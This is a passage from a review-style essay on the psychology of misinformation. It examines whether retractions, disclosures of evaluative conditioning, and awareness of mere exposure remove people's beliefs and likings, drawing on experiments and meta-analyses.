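According to the mental-model account, a reader builds a picture of the event in which each part helps to explain the next. The paint explains how a small electrical fault led to a violent fire, so retracting it leaves a gap. As *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea, people find such gaps uncomfortable and may prefer a complete but false model to an incomplete but true one. Suggesting arson as the cause helps people stop relying on the paint because it fills the gap.

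According to the retrieval account, the error arises when the person answers a question. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes some effort. People who don't recall it, or recall it too faintly, answer as though the cylinders had been there. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes this as a competition between the false information and its correction. The account resembles the theory that people store a denial as a tag on the original idea and sometimes fail to check the tag.

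The high recall of the retraction is consistent with the retrieval account. A question about corrections prompts people to remember the retraction, so the same person can answer it correctly and still forget the retraction when answering a question about toxic fumes, which has no such prompt. The benefit of the arson evidence is consistent with both accounts, since the evidence could fill a gap in the story or simply give people something else to remember.

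Connor Desai and Reimers ran a better test in two further experiments. One group read nothing about paint or gas until the retraction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" them had been empty. These readers had no earlier model of the fire with paint in it to give up. Yet they used the paint and gas in their answers about as often as people who had read the original claim and then its retraction. The result was the same for the 157 people who wrote their own answers and the 166 who divided points. Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that people search their memory for possible causes and fail to retrieve the correction.

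Laurent and colleagues object that everyone in these experiments read about the paint in some form. The two groups might have scored the same because the retraction had worked completely in both, and the remaining answers might have been guesses. Connor Desai and Reimers had decided against including a group that never heard of the paint because their scoring was strict and they thought few people would mention oil paint or gas cylinders unprompted. Their reasoning works well for the written answers but poorly for the points, because the list of explanations included gas cylinders. The written answers also count against the objection because people who read no retraction mentioned the paint and gas no more often than the other two groups, which would be odd if the retraction had worked completely. Perhaps some participants had not read carefully, since only a little over half reported the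 correction when asked.

These results are evidence against the idea that people cling to a model they have already built. They are compatible with a weaker version of the mental-model account, because readers who saw paint mentioned only in the retraction still had explosions to explain, and gas cylinders were the best explanation available. Students who read about the shop across the street also had paint in memory but hardly used it. Most plausibly, both accounts are partly right, and people look for a cause that would explain what happened but often fail to recall that it has been ruled out.

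### How much influence remains?

Studies of retractions usually report their results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. Laurent and colleagues calculate a *d* of 1.52 for one of the 1994 experiments, comparing people who had read about the paint and its retraction with people who had read from the start that the closet was empty.

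They then repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers, who divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Participants who had read the retracted claim gave the paint and gas 21.7 of the 60 points, compared with 15.8 in the control group. Spreading the points evenly would give them 15. The effect size (*d*) was 0.69, less than half the original, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.29. The effect is probably real, but the first estimates seem to have been too large.

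The two best-known meta-analyses differ greatly, although combining the results of many experiments should give a steadier figure. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and put the influence that persists after correction at *d* = 0.75 to 1.06, depending on the analysis. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and reported a correlation of −0.05, where the minus sign means that some influence remained after correction. With groups of equal size, this corresponds to a *d* of about 0.10.

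Both figures concern D − C, the gap between people who received a correction and a baseline free of the misinformation. Neither gives the share of the original effect that persisted, because that also depends on how large the effect was. D − C is one point if a false claim raises a belief by one point and the correction does nothing, or if the claim raises it by ten points and the correction removes nine.

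Chan and colleagues also report that the misinformation had a very large effect (*d* = 2.41 to 3.08) and that corrections had a large one (1.14 to 1.33). Dividing the effect that persisted after correction by the initial effect suggests that roughly a third remained. Subtracting the effect of the correction from the initial effect suggests that somewhat more than half remained. The two estimates would agree if every figure came from the same people and the scores had the same spread throughout, so the disagreement is a sign of how rough these averages are. By either estimate, corrections removed a good deal of the misinformation's effect.

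An initial effect of that size is typical of invented stories. Before the experiment, no participant has an opinion about what was in the closet, so one message can determine their answer. People already have opinions on vaccines or a well-known politician, so a single false claim moves them less. A set of studies with more topics like these would have a smaller D − C even if corrections worked no better. The way researchers measure the effect can also make it larger. Participants who haven't read about the paint rarely mention it, so scores in the control group barely vary, and dividing by a small spread produces a large *d*.

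The average of −0.05 also combines corrections made in very different circumstances, and probably describes few of them well. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview and came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had met the claim several times, or when time had passed before the correction.

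In the 2017 meta-analysis, more detailed corrections went with a larger effect of correction but also, surprisingly, with more persistence of the misinformation, according to a press release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017). This does not necessarily mean that detail backfires. The initial effect of the misinformation (M − C) is the sum of what a correction removes (M − D) and what it leaves (D − C). If both parts were larger in the studies with detailed corrections, the misinformation in those studies had probably been more persuasive from the start. Chan and colleagues also found that persistence was stronger when people had come up with reasons in support of the misinformation, which fits the firefighter experiments.

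### The average that came out near zero

Chan and Albarracin published another meta-analysis in 2023, on false claims about science. After correcting some coding errors, they had 245 results, and their main finding was that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful" (*d* = 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26). The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites the original version of this finding as evidence that efforts to correct misinformation about COVID-19 and climate change had failed overall.

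The figure of 0.11 averages two different quantities, so it does not measure how much corrections reduced false beliefs. Chan and Albarracin counted results of the form M − D, which show how much a correction removed, as positive. They counted results of the form D − C, which show how much influence remained, as negative. In the example of Anna's tea, the pictures added two points of liking and the explanation removed one, leaving one. This method would average +1 and −1 to get zero, although the explanation had removed half of the effect.

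Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares the method to judging a diet. Someone who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five is five pounds lighter and five short of the goal, but nobody would average the two and say that the diet did nothing. When Simmons analysed the two effects separately, corrections reduced false beliefs by *d* = 0.48, and the remaining influence was 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, make the same criticism in the journal that published the meta-analysis, and attribute the null result to "inappropriate pooling".

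Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined measure in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They had planned to study what makes corrections more or less successful, not to estimate their average effect. Only 28% of the experiments reported both kinds of result, so combining them let the analysis use more data. They also define "debunking" as showing a claim to be false rather than merely lowering belief in it. On their definition, a score of zero means that as much influence persisted as the correction removed.

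That last point supports most of the critics' argument. If zero means a tie between removal and persistence, a result near zero suggests that corrections removed about half of the influence, but most readers would take "not successful" to mean that they removed none. The reply also gives a separate figure for the effect of corrections, *d* = 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This is lower than Simmons's figure because the statistical models differ, but it is clearly above zero.

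Chan and Albarracin have a stronger argument about publication bias. In their data, studies of correction seemed to be missing results in which the correction failed, and studies of persistence seemed to be missing results in which little persisted. The combined results looked more balanced. But combining two sets of studies with opposite gaps can make the total look balanced even though both sets are still missing results. Corrections may therefore be less effective than 0.39 or 0.48 suggests, and persistence may be weaker than it looks.

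The two sides even disagree about how other researchers have used the finding. Butler and colleagues judged that 18 of 52 papers citing the meta-analysis took it to show that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracin counted only six in the same 52 papers.

Simmons warns against citing even his own separate averages, because they combine studies that asked very different questions and some that may be badly designed. The same warning applies to the meta-analyses of 2017 and 2020. The data do support the modest conclusion that corrections of science misinformation usually reduce false beliefs but usually leave some of its influence behind. Dividing 0.39 by the sum of 0.39 and 0.48 gives a persistence share of 45%, but this is little more than a guess because the two numbers come largely from different experiments. A better estimate requires individual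 experiments that include all three groups.

### Accusations against a person

Mickelberg and colleagues ran three such experiments, each with about 300 Americans. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull, such as that he likes to sing in the car. In the first experiment, one statement accused him of having an affair with his best friend's wife. In the second it accused him of kicking his dog in the head, and in the third of cutting down his neighbours' beloved chestnut tree. Some participants later read a retraction, others did not, and a control group read a harmless statement in place of the accusation. Everyone then rated how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

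| Accusation | Fall in likability without a retraction | Fall that remained after the retraction | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affair | 0.74 | 0.15 | 20% |
| Kicked his dog | 1.51 | 0.31 | 21% |
| Cut down the tree | 0.69 | −0.08 (a slight rise) | −12% |

Mickelberg and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed because only one of their three experiments, the one with the accusation about the dog, found a statistically reliable effect after the retraction. About a fifth of the damage from that accusation remained, and the share was almost the same for the accusation about the affair. The dog accusation had initially done about twice as much damage, so its remaining effect was easier to detect. Further tests could not establish that the effects in the other two experiments were negligible. The combined estimate was a small fall in likability, with an interval that included zero.

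The retractions in these experiments worked far better than the one in the warehouse story. Participants also answered questions designed to reveal whether they still relied on the accusation, and on this measure the persistence share was 6% for the affair, 12% for the dog and less than 1% for the tree. The retractions were hard to miss because each began with "RETRACTION" in capitals and denied the act outright, whereas readers of the warehouse story had to notice that one police message contradicted another.

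Another explanation, from the mental-model account, is that John's life makes sense without the affair, while a violent fire needs a cause. Mickelberg and colleagues tried to create a similar need by adding a statement that the accusation would explain. For example, John took the dog to the vet for a head injury, which the retraction left unexplained. This might be why the dog story kept some influence. But in the tree story, John enjoyed a clear view of the river now that the tree was gone. That equally needed an explanation, yet the story kept no detectable influence.

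Earlier studies of politicians found more persistence. Thorson studied "belief echoes", which are attitudes that stay changed after a person accepts that the claim behind them is false. Participants read that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. Even after a correction, they rated the candidate lower than people who had never read the claim. According to Mickelberg and colleagues, this happened only when the candidate belonged to the party that the participant opposed.

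Thorson proposes two ways an echo can arise. A negative claim may affect voters' feelings more strongly than its correction does, leaving them with a dislike they may be unable to justify. Sherman and Kim's students similarly kept preferring characters whose pleasant meanings were false. Alternatively, people may reason that a candidate who attracts one false accusation has probably done something else wrong. This argument is weak, since false accusations are easy to make. It would be more tempting if the candidate belonged to the opposing party, because people already suspect that party's candidates.

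John belonged to no party, and participants knew nothing about him that would make the accusations more believable. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest that retracted claims may last longer when they match what people already think about a group. They cite their earlier study, in which a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still affected how people judged a patient. An easy, direct test would be to make the same accusation against John with and without a party label, and then retract it.

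## Does a liking created by pairing survive being told that the pairing means nothing?

The experimenter made no claim about Anna's tea by showing photographs of puppies beside it, so there is nothing to retract, and the experimenter can only tell her that the pairing carried no information. Psychologists call a change in liking that comes from such pairings evaluative conditioning. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes et al., 2020) gives the example of advertisers who show a perfume beside pictures of a famous actress. Seeing something repeatedly can also make people like it more, but pairing can make them like it more or less, depending on what appears beside it.

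### The standard experiment

*Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) uses a typical procedure. Participants see names from two invented groups, the Niffians (names ending in "nif") and the Laapians (names ending in "lap"). Each name appears for two and a half seconds beside a drawing. Niffian names always come with something pleasant, such as a flower or an ice cream, and Laapian names with something unpleasant, such as a snake. Twenty pairings take just over a minute. The experimenters then measure how much participants like each group.

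In a direct measure, people report their liking, for instance by rating how warmly they feel towards Niffians on a ten-point scale. In an indirect measure, researchers infer liking from how people perform on another task. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people use two keys to sort names and words as fast as they can. In one round, Niffian names share a key with pleasant words, and in another, Laapian names do. Someone who prefers Niffians usually sorts faster in the first of these, and the score is the difference in speed. In evaluative priming, a face appears briefly before a word that people must classify as pleasant or unpleasant, and a face they like speeds up their responses to pleasant words. In the affect misattribution procedure, people judge how pleasant a Chinese character is just after seeing a face, and their feelings about the face influence the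 judgment.

Most of these experiments have no separate control group. If chance decides which item goes with the pleasant pictures, people should like the two items equally on average before any pairing, so a difference of zero serves as the control score (C). The persistence share is then the difference in liking among people who received a disclosure, divided by the difference among people who did not.

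### Associations or beliefs?

According to associative theories, seeing the tea with puppies links the two in memory, whatever the person believes about the pairing, and this link makes the tea feel pleasant. In an influential version, people asked to rate the tea directly then check their first reaction and discount it if they think it has no valid basis. This version predicts that a disclosure will change Anna's rating of the tea more than it changes her IAT score.

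According to propositional theories, pairing affects liking only through a belief about how two things are related, such as "this tea goes with nice things". Such a belief can form from a few pairings or a single sentence. Anna's liking should therefore weaken on both kinds of measure once she believes the pairing meant nothing.

Some evidence favours an explanation based on beliefs. In their first study, Kurdi and Banaji showed 1,145 people between four and 24 pairings and found that the number made no reliable difference to IAT scores. Four pairings, or ten seconds of pictures, were enough to produce an effect, although many associative theories describe a slow process that needs many repetitions. *The Influence of Extinction and Counterconditioning Instructions on Evaluative Conditioning Effects* (Gast and De Houwer, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by De Houwer in which participants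 only read that certain nonsense words would later appear with pleasant or unpleasant photographs. The IAT showed a preference for the words that were to appear with pleasant photographs, although no pairing had taken place. Associative theories could allow links to form quickly or from words alone, but they would then be harder to distinguish from belief-based theories.

### Pairings that people know are irrelevant

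*The effect of irrelevant pairings on evaluative responses* (Moran, 2024) tested disclosure in three preregistered experiments with 1,052 participants in total. In the first, participants learned that the paired items were unrelated. This reduced the effect of the pairings but did not eliminate it.

People who know that a picture is irrelevant may still see no harm in letting it influence them. In the second experiment, participants were therefore asked to resist the influence, but the pairings changed how much they liked the items anyway. People may also rely on an irrelevant picture when they have no better information, so participants in the third experiment also received information relevant to how good or bad the items were. The irrelevant pairings still had an effect.

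The last two results show that some influence remained, but resisting or having better information might still have made it much smaller. The second experiment also probably tested prevention, since a request to resist makes most sense before or during the pairings, whereas Anna heard the explanation when she already liked the tea.

Neither theory, in its simplest form, predicts the whole pattern. If links formed regardless of belief and nothing corrected them later, the disclosure should have made no difference. If liking followed belief, people who accepted the disclosure should have kept none of the liking that the pairing created. The two-step version, in which the links are corrected later, can explain why the disclosure reduced the liking without eliminating it. So can a propositional theory that allows people to reason hastily or doubt the disclosure.

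### Trying to like the opposite

A more demanding test is to ask people to reverse the influence. *Evidence Suggestive of Uncontrollable Attitude Acquisition replicates in an Instructions-based Evaluative Conditioning* (Corneille, Mierop and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments by Hütter and Sweldens in which some participants were told to form a bad impression of brands that appeared with pleasant pictures and a good impression of brands that appeared with unpleasant ones. They only partly succeeded, and their reversed preference was weaker than the ordinary preference of people told to go along with the pictures. Hütter and Sweldens concluded that an influence people could not control was working against their efforts.

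Corneille and colleagues repeated the test with 188 people but left out the pairings. Participants studied 12 unfamiliar products that they were told would later appear with pleasant pictures, and another 12 that would appear with unpleasant ones. They then judged the products before any pictures appeared. Some were told to judge each product in line with its expected pictures, and others were told to do the opposite. The reversal was again incomplete.

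To separate the two influences, the researchers used a simple model of each judgment. With probability *c*, a participant judges the product as instructed. If that fails, the participant goes along with the pictures with probability *u*, whatever the instruction was. If that fails too, the participant guesses. The estimates were *c* = 0.36 and *u* = 0.30. The model then gives the difference between how often people call the "pleasant" products positive and how often they call the "unpleasant" ones positive:

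with instructions to go along: *c* + (1 − *c*)*u* = 0.36 + 0.19 = 0.55

with instructions to reverse: (1 − *c*)*u* − *c* = 0.19 − 0.36 = −0.17

So the ordinary preference was 55 percentage points, and the reversed one only 17.

Repeated pairing cannot have caused the shortfall, because there were no pairings. An incomplete reversal is therefore poor evidence that links form automatically when people see two things together. Corneille and colleagues suggest that people may have to form the ordinary impression before they can reverse it, and may later recall only the first impression. This resembles the theory that people store a denial as a tag, which they sometimes lose. The researchers also warn that *u* may not measure a single psychological process. For instance, a participant who misread the instruction to reverse would raise *u*.

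The reversal also went further than a disclosure requires. If a pairing means nothing, it should make no difference to liking, but these participants slightly preferred the products linked to garbage and injuries. Moran's participants, who only had to resist the influence, kept some of the preference that the pairing had created. It would be worth testing whether people come closer to indifference when they aim for the opposite preference, though some of them would then overcorrect.

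### Telling people afterwards

In their second study, Kurdi and Banaji varied when people learned that the pairings were uninformative. The analysis included 1,365 participants who saw the Niffian and Laapian names. Some read that the pairings revealed something fundamental about the two groups, while others read that the computer had generated the pairings at random. They read this either before or after seeing the pairings, and then took an IAT.

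Among people who read the information beforehand, the average IAT score was about 0.30 if they thought the pairings were meaningful and 0.20 if they thought they were random. (These figures come from the regression results. The stated coding of the groups contradicts the direction of the effect that Kurdi and Banaji report, so the figures here follow the reported direction.) The warning left about two thirds of the effect. Among people who read the information afterwards, the scores for the two descriptions were nearly the same, at 0.26 and 0.28. Disclosure at that point had no detectable effect, though the results are also consistent with a reduction of perhaps a quarter.

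This comparison has several weaknesses. People who had read that the pairings were meaningful may have formed a stronger preference than people who read nothing, so the share is not quite the usual one. The IAT always began with the round that favoured Niffians, and people often do better on the combination they meet first, so a score of zero may not mean indifference. The difference between telling people before and after was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the analysis included the 483 people who had misremembered which group went with which kind of picture.

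Kurdi and Banaji cite several other studies that also suggest relational information has less effect when it comes after the pairings. Such information tells people how two paired things are connected, for example whether a medicine shown beside a picture of a rash causes the rash or prevents it. In one of these studies, by Hu, Gawronski and Balas in 2017, relational information did not consistently change results on indirect measures.

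Peters and Gawronski studied false statements about people instead of pictures. *Carving Cognition at its Joints* (Peters, 2011), a doctoral thesis, reports that 28 students in the first experiment read about 20 good or bad acts attributed to each of four men and learned immediately after each one whether it was true. Both their ratings and their indirect scores reflected this information. In a later experiment, delayed information still changed the ratings but had less effect on the indirect measure.

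*The Effect of the Validity of Co-occurrence on Automatic and Deliberate Evaluation* (Moran, Bar-Anan and Nosek, 2017) questioned this last result because the indirect measure, evaluative priming, was unreliable and might have missed a weak preference. It reports six larger experiments with 1,750 people in total. Participants imagined starting a new job, where a friend called Lisa told them eight facts about each of four co-workers. Lisa then realised she had mixed up two of the men, so each had done everything she had said about the other.

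If the correction had worked fully, people would have preferred the man who had really behaved well as strongly as if Lisa had got the facts right from the start. Without the correction, they would presumably have preferred the wrong man just as strongly. In the first IAT experiment, the correction therefore had to move ratings from −4.04 to 4.04, a change of 8.08 points. It moved them to 3.55, which was 0.49 points short, or 6% of the required change. The table gives the same calculation for the IAT and for the repeat experiment.

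| | Preference for the better man, facts right from the start | Preference for the better man after the mix-up | Persistence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings, first experiment | 4.04 | 3.55 | 6% |
| IAT, first experiment | 0.36 | 0.16 | 28% |
| Direct ratings, repeat | 4.49 | 3.99 | 6% |
| IAT, repeat | 0.44 | 0.20 | 27% |

More of the discredited impression survived on the IAT than in the ratings, as the two-step theory predicts. But the four experiments with other indirect measures found no such gap. Evaluative priming was again unreliable, which could explain two of these null results. The affect misattribution procedure is usually reliable, so its results are harder to dismiss. The extra persistence may have more to do with the IAT than with quick reactions in general.

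The correction in these experiments also told Lisa's listeners what each man had really done, so they could replace a bad impression with a good one. Anna learns nothing about the tea that could replace the impression the puppies created. The 6% figure is therefore probably too optimistic as a guide to what disclosure would do for her.

Very few experiments disclose this kind of manipulation after the liking has formed. Kurdi and Banaji's experiment is close to Anna's case, but it focused on an indirect measure and gave people one sentence about a computer making the pairings at random, rather than a full account of the procedure. Sherman and Kim's students kept roughly 40% of their preference for the formerly pleasant Chinese characters, but like Lisa's listeners, they were given new information to replace the old. The larger literature on warnings can't fill this gap if timing matters as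 much as Kurdi and Banaji's results suggest.

### Obliging participants and sceptical ones

Critics have long suspected that participants in conditioning experiments give the ratings they think the experimenter wants. Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) trace the dispute to an experiment that Staats and Staats published in 1958. Participants saw the names of nationalities while hearing words, and one nationality always came with positive words and another with negative ones. They later rated the nationality paired with positive words as more pleasant. Critics replied that participants might have noticed the pattern and worked out the experiment's purpose.

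*Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies* (Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek, 2010) reports two studies with 1,161 people, in which pairing affected liking more among those who remembered the pairings more accurately and confidently. Propositional theories predict this, but so does the critics' explanation that participants are obliging the experimenter, since only people who remember the pairings can do so.

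Disclosure changes how an obliging participant would answer. Someone who has just heard that the pictures are irrelevant will probably assume that the sensible answer is to have no preference, which would make the measured persistence share too low, as with other debriefings. This objection is more damaging to the experiment by Corneille and colleagues, because its instructions told participants outright which products to like, and their ratings may have reflected how well they could follow those instructions.

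The opposite worry is that people don't believe the disclosure. Kurdi and Banaji point out that people usually assume what others show or tell them is relevant. An experimenter who spends a minute showing pictures and asks people to learn the pattern seems to have a reason for it, and a single sentence may not persuade them otherwise.

In this experiment, participants also had some evidence against what they were told. Across all 20 pairings, pleasant drawings always went with one group and unpleasant drawings with the other. If the computer had chosen pleasant or unpleasant at random each time, a split this perfect would happen about once in half a million runs. A careful participant might reasonably have concluded that the pairings were not random. Anna's experimenter avoided this problem by explaining that one coin toss had decided which logo went with which kind of photograph.

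Moran, Bar-Anan and Nosek checked whether people had understood the mix-up. In the experiments with priming and the IAT, between 68% and 80% gave correct and reasonably confident answers about all four men, and the pattern of results was much the same among them. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the results, but people can understand a statement and still doubt it. Experimenters could ask participants whether they think the pairings meant anything. If only the doubters keep their liking, a more convincing disclosure might remove it, but better explanations won't help much if people who are fully convinced keep it too.

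### Undoing a pairing by experience

An experimenter can also try to undo the pairing without explaining it. In extinction, the item that used to appear with pleasant pictures now appears alone. Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at a signal that no longer brought food, but likings are harder to remove this way. Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) found that showing the items alone afterwards did not change how much people liked or disliked them. Most later studies also found no change, according to Gast and De Houwer, but many may have been too small to detect a modest one. A meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues found that extinction does reduce the effect of pairing, though a substantial part remains.

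One explanation is that a dog learns to expect food, and each signal without food proves the expectation wrong. Anna doesn't expect puppies to appear when she sees the tea, so seeing the logo by itself contradicts nothing she believes. It also gives her no reason to think the earlier pairing was an accident.

In counterconditioning, the experimenter shows the item with pictures of the opposite kind, so Anna would now see her favourite tea beside mould. Only a few studies have tried this, but they consistently found that it weakens the original liking. However, even if Anna's rating returned to where it started, that would be because an unpleasant association now offset the pleasant one, and the experimenter would owe her an explanation for the new association as well.

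Gast and De Houwer tested whether just telling people that the pairings would later stop or be switched would weaken the preference. Seventy students read that one product, either a toothpaste or a toilet paper, would appear with pleasant photographs and the other with unpleasant ones. Students who read nothing more strongly preferred the first product (*d* = 0.82). The preference was only 0.16 among those who also read that the products would later appear alone, and 0.22 among those who read that the photographs would later be switched. The reduction among students told that the products would appear alone is doubtful, because it did not appear when the analysis included only students who remembered the instructions correctly. In two further experiments with the IAT, only the announcement of a switch reduced the preference, and only when the researchers combined the data.

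An earlier study by Lipp and colleagues found that such announcements had no effect until the pairings themselves changed. Gast and De Houwer suspect that the participants in that study paid too little attention to the instructions, which said only that the pairings would be "reversed" and left people to work out what they would see.

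## Does knowing that a liking comes from familiarity remove it?

Anna saw each tea logo twenty times. The photographs explain why she came to like one logo more than the other, but the repetition may also have made her like both more than a logo she had never seen. This is the mere-exposure effect, an increase in liking caused by repeated encounters alone. Robert Zajonc described it in 1968, and *Prior Source Exposure and Persuasion* (Weisbuch, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2003) refers to more than 200 experiments that found it.

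In a typical experiment, people see unfamiliar faces, shapes or invented words several times and later rate them alongside new ones, which serve as the control. As with pairing, there is no claim to retract, so experimenters could only tell people that they have seen an item before and that seeing it made them like it.

### Ease mistaken for liking

The most influential explanation is based on fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Repetition increases fluency. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, had students read an online article while banner ads, including one for an unfamiliar camera brand, rotated above it. The students later tried to identify the brand in a blurred picture that slowly became clearer. This took an average of 9.0 seconds for students who had never seen the ad, 8.3 seconds after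 five showings and 7.9 seconds after twenty. Positive reactions to the ad rose from 3.91 to 4.73 and then 5.11 on a nine-point scale, even though students were no better than chance at picking out the ad they had seen.

Fluency can also increase liking without repeated showings. In one experiment in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998), people found a picture prettier when a matching image shown beforehand made it easier to see.

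People notice that something feels easy but often can't tell why, so they may attribute the ease to whatever they are judging. Weisbuch and colleagues describe an experiment in which a burst of noise seemed quieter when it accompanied a sentence people had just heard. In their own first experiment, female students read an essay in favour of a tax rise next to a photograph of its author. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 3.37 among students who had not seen the author's face before, 4.18 among those who had seen it four times, and 4.19 among those who had seen it only in flashes too brief to notice. Only the students who had knowingly seen the face rated the author as reliably more attractive. Students who had seen only the flashes had no reason to connect the ease with her face, and apparently took it as a sign that the argument was good.

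If liking comes from misreading ease in this way, people who trace the ease to repetition should discount it. Anna could reason that the logo is easy to take in because she has seen it twenty times, and that this is no evidence of how attractive it is. If she corrected by the right amount, the persistence share would be zero. Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino, who developed this account, thought that recognising an item is enough to trigger the correction, without deliberate reasoning. If so, exposure should increase liking most in people who don't remember the item.

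Other explanations don't make this prediction. If ease is pleasant in itself, it may stay pleasant when people know where it comes from. If people like familiar things because new ones make them uneasy, recognising an item should reassure them and make them like it more.

### Five milliseconds against five hundred

Bornstein and D'Agostino tested their prediction in 1992 with polygons, abstract figures and photographs. De Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) describe the design in *Exposure Is Not Enough*. Participants saw some items for 5 milliseconds at a time and others for 500, up to twenty times each. Liking rose with the number of showings at both durations, but more for the 5-millisecond items. Recognition improved with repetition only for the 500-millisecond items. The discounting account explains this pattern well, because people could correct only for exposures they remembered.

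But people also saw the two sets of items for different lengths of time. Twenty clear views of a polygon may be boring, and Bornstein found in other work that boredom weakens the effect. The result has also been hard to repeat. Newell and Shanks compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds in three experiments and found increased liking only for the items shown longest and most often, which people also recognised best. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no effect for unrecognised items in three further experiments.

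To separate the effect of awareness from that of duration, De Zilva and colleagues showed a shape to one eye while flashing patterns at the other, which can keep the shape out of awareness for a full second. They asked 1,005 students after every showing whether they had seen a shape. Liking rose slightly with repetition for shapes the students had seen (*d* = 0.17) and hardly at all for those they had not (*d* = 0.02). The difference between these effects was not reliable, so this experiment alone doesn't show that awareness helps. In a second experiment, with faces, the effect again appeared only when people were aware of the faces. Together, these studies make it doubtful that exposure works better when people don't notice it.

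### Telling people that everything is old

In two experiments in 1994, Bornstein and D'Agostino manipulated what people believed about their earlier exposure. Before participants rated a mixture of old and new items, the researchers told some that they had seen all the items before, some that all the items were new, and some nothing. Chenier describes both experiments in a 2010 doctoral thesis, *On the Cognitive Origins of Aesthetic Pleasure*.

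In the first experiment, the earlier exposures were too brief to notice. People who believed they had seen every item before gave lower ratings to old and new items alike. The mere-exposure effect is the gap between ratings of old and new items, so lowering both does not close it, even though the drop resembles discounting. Chenier suggests that people may have expected old items to be boring, and notes that Bornstein and D'Agostino conceded that participants may have been responding to what the instructions implied.

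The second experiment, in which people could see the items clearly, produced better evidence. The instructions did not affect ratings of new items. People who believed everything was old gave old items the lowest ratings and did not prefer them to new ones. People told nothing rated old items higher, and people who believed everything was new rated them highest.

Lee (1994), in *The Mere Exposure Effect*, ran a very similar experiment. By Chenier's account, the preference for old patterns was again weaker among people who believed they had seen all the patterns before. They liked the old patterns as much as the other group did, but they liked the new patterns slightly more than that group did, perhaps because these now seemed familiar too.

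Chenier tested this with 40 students, who rated patterns of dots without being told which were old. One group rated mostly old patterns and the other mostly new ones, which Chenier expected to shape what each group believed. Chenier compared the ratings of a pattern typical of a set the students had just seen with those of one typical of an unseen set. In the mostly old group, the familiar kind averaged 5.88 out of nine and the unfamiliar kind 5.59. In the mostly new group, the averages were 5.88 and 5.08. The gap was smaller in the mostly old group, at 0.29 rather than 0.80, because that group rated the unfamiliar kind higher, while the average rating of the familiar kind was the same in both groups.

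As in Lee's study, the gap shrank because ratings of the unfamiliar pattern rose, though in both studies that rise fell just short of statistical significance. The persistence share of 36% (0.29 divided by 0.80) is therefore weak evidence that most of the added liking had gone. Chenier's test was also limited because the students had seen only variations on the typical patterns, not the patterns themselves, and a group of twenty is small.

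The second experiment by Weisbuch and colleagues gives more support to discounting. A speaker was more persuasive to people who had knowingly seen her before, but not when a cue prompted them to recall the earlier exposure. However, a familiar face is obviously a poor reason to support a tax, so people may find it easier to correct their opinion of the tax than their liking for the face.

### Recognised logos

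Stafford and Grimes (2012), in *Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect*, put ten unfamiliar logos in the corner of the slides for three psychology lectures. Each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total, and the lecturers never mentioned them. Three days after the third lecture, 230 students saw pairs of one old and one new logo and chose which they preferred. They chose the old one 58% of the time in one year's class and 61% in the next. In a separate round, they said which logo in each pair they remembered.

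Students were more likely to prefer an old logo if they recognised it, and the surer they were, the more likely they were to prefer it. This is the opposite of what the discounting account predicts. They also tended to prefer new logos they wrongly thought they remembered, and did so 62.8% of the time when they were sure of the false memory.

Stafford and Grimes conclude that memory strengthens the effect, but they did not assign which logos each student would recognise. A student who likes a logo may take that as a sign of having seen it before, which would explain the false memories particularly well. The statistical analysis allowed for each logo's general attractiveness, but not for individual students' tastes. The results still count against the idea that recognition automatically triggers a correction, because such a correction should have worked against the pattern Stafford and Grimes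 found.

These findings may differ because people were doing different things when they made their judgements. In the four studies in *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019) asked people for memory judgements as well as ratings of pleasantness. People rated items they judged to be old as more pleasant than usual, and items they judged to be new as less pleasant. Grybinas and colleagues suggest that people enjoy finding what they are looking for in memory. Students trying to remember logos might therefore enjoy recognising them, whereas someone who has just been told that every item is old has nothing to look for.

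This could explain why the instructions in 1994 and the memory test in 2012 had opposite effects, but not why the effect was larger at 5 milliseconds. Boredom might explain the larger effect, but that result may also have been a fluke, given the failed attempts to repeat it.

### How large is the effect to begin with?

Some of this disagreement may come from using small studies to measure a small effect. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 people for three experiments with invented words and unfamiliar food brands. On a nine-point scale, people's liking for the items shown more often was only 0.13 points higher in the first two experiments combined, and 0.09 points higher in the third. The increase was statistically reliable only among people who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often, but the analysis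 could not establish that memory was the reason.

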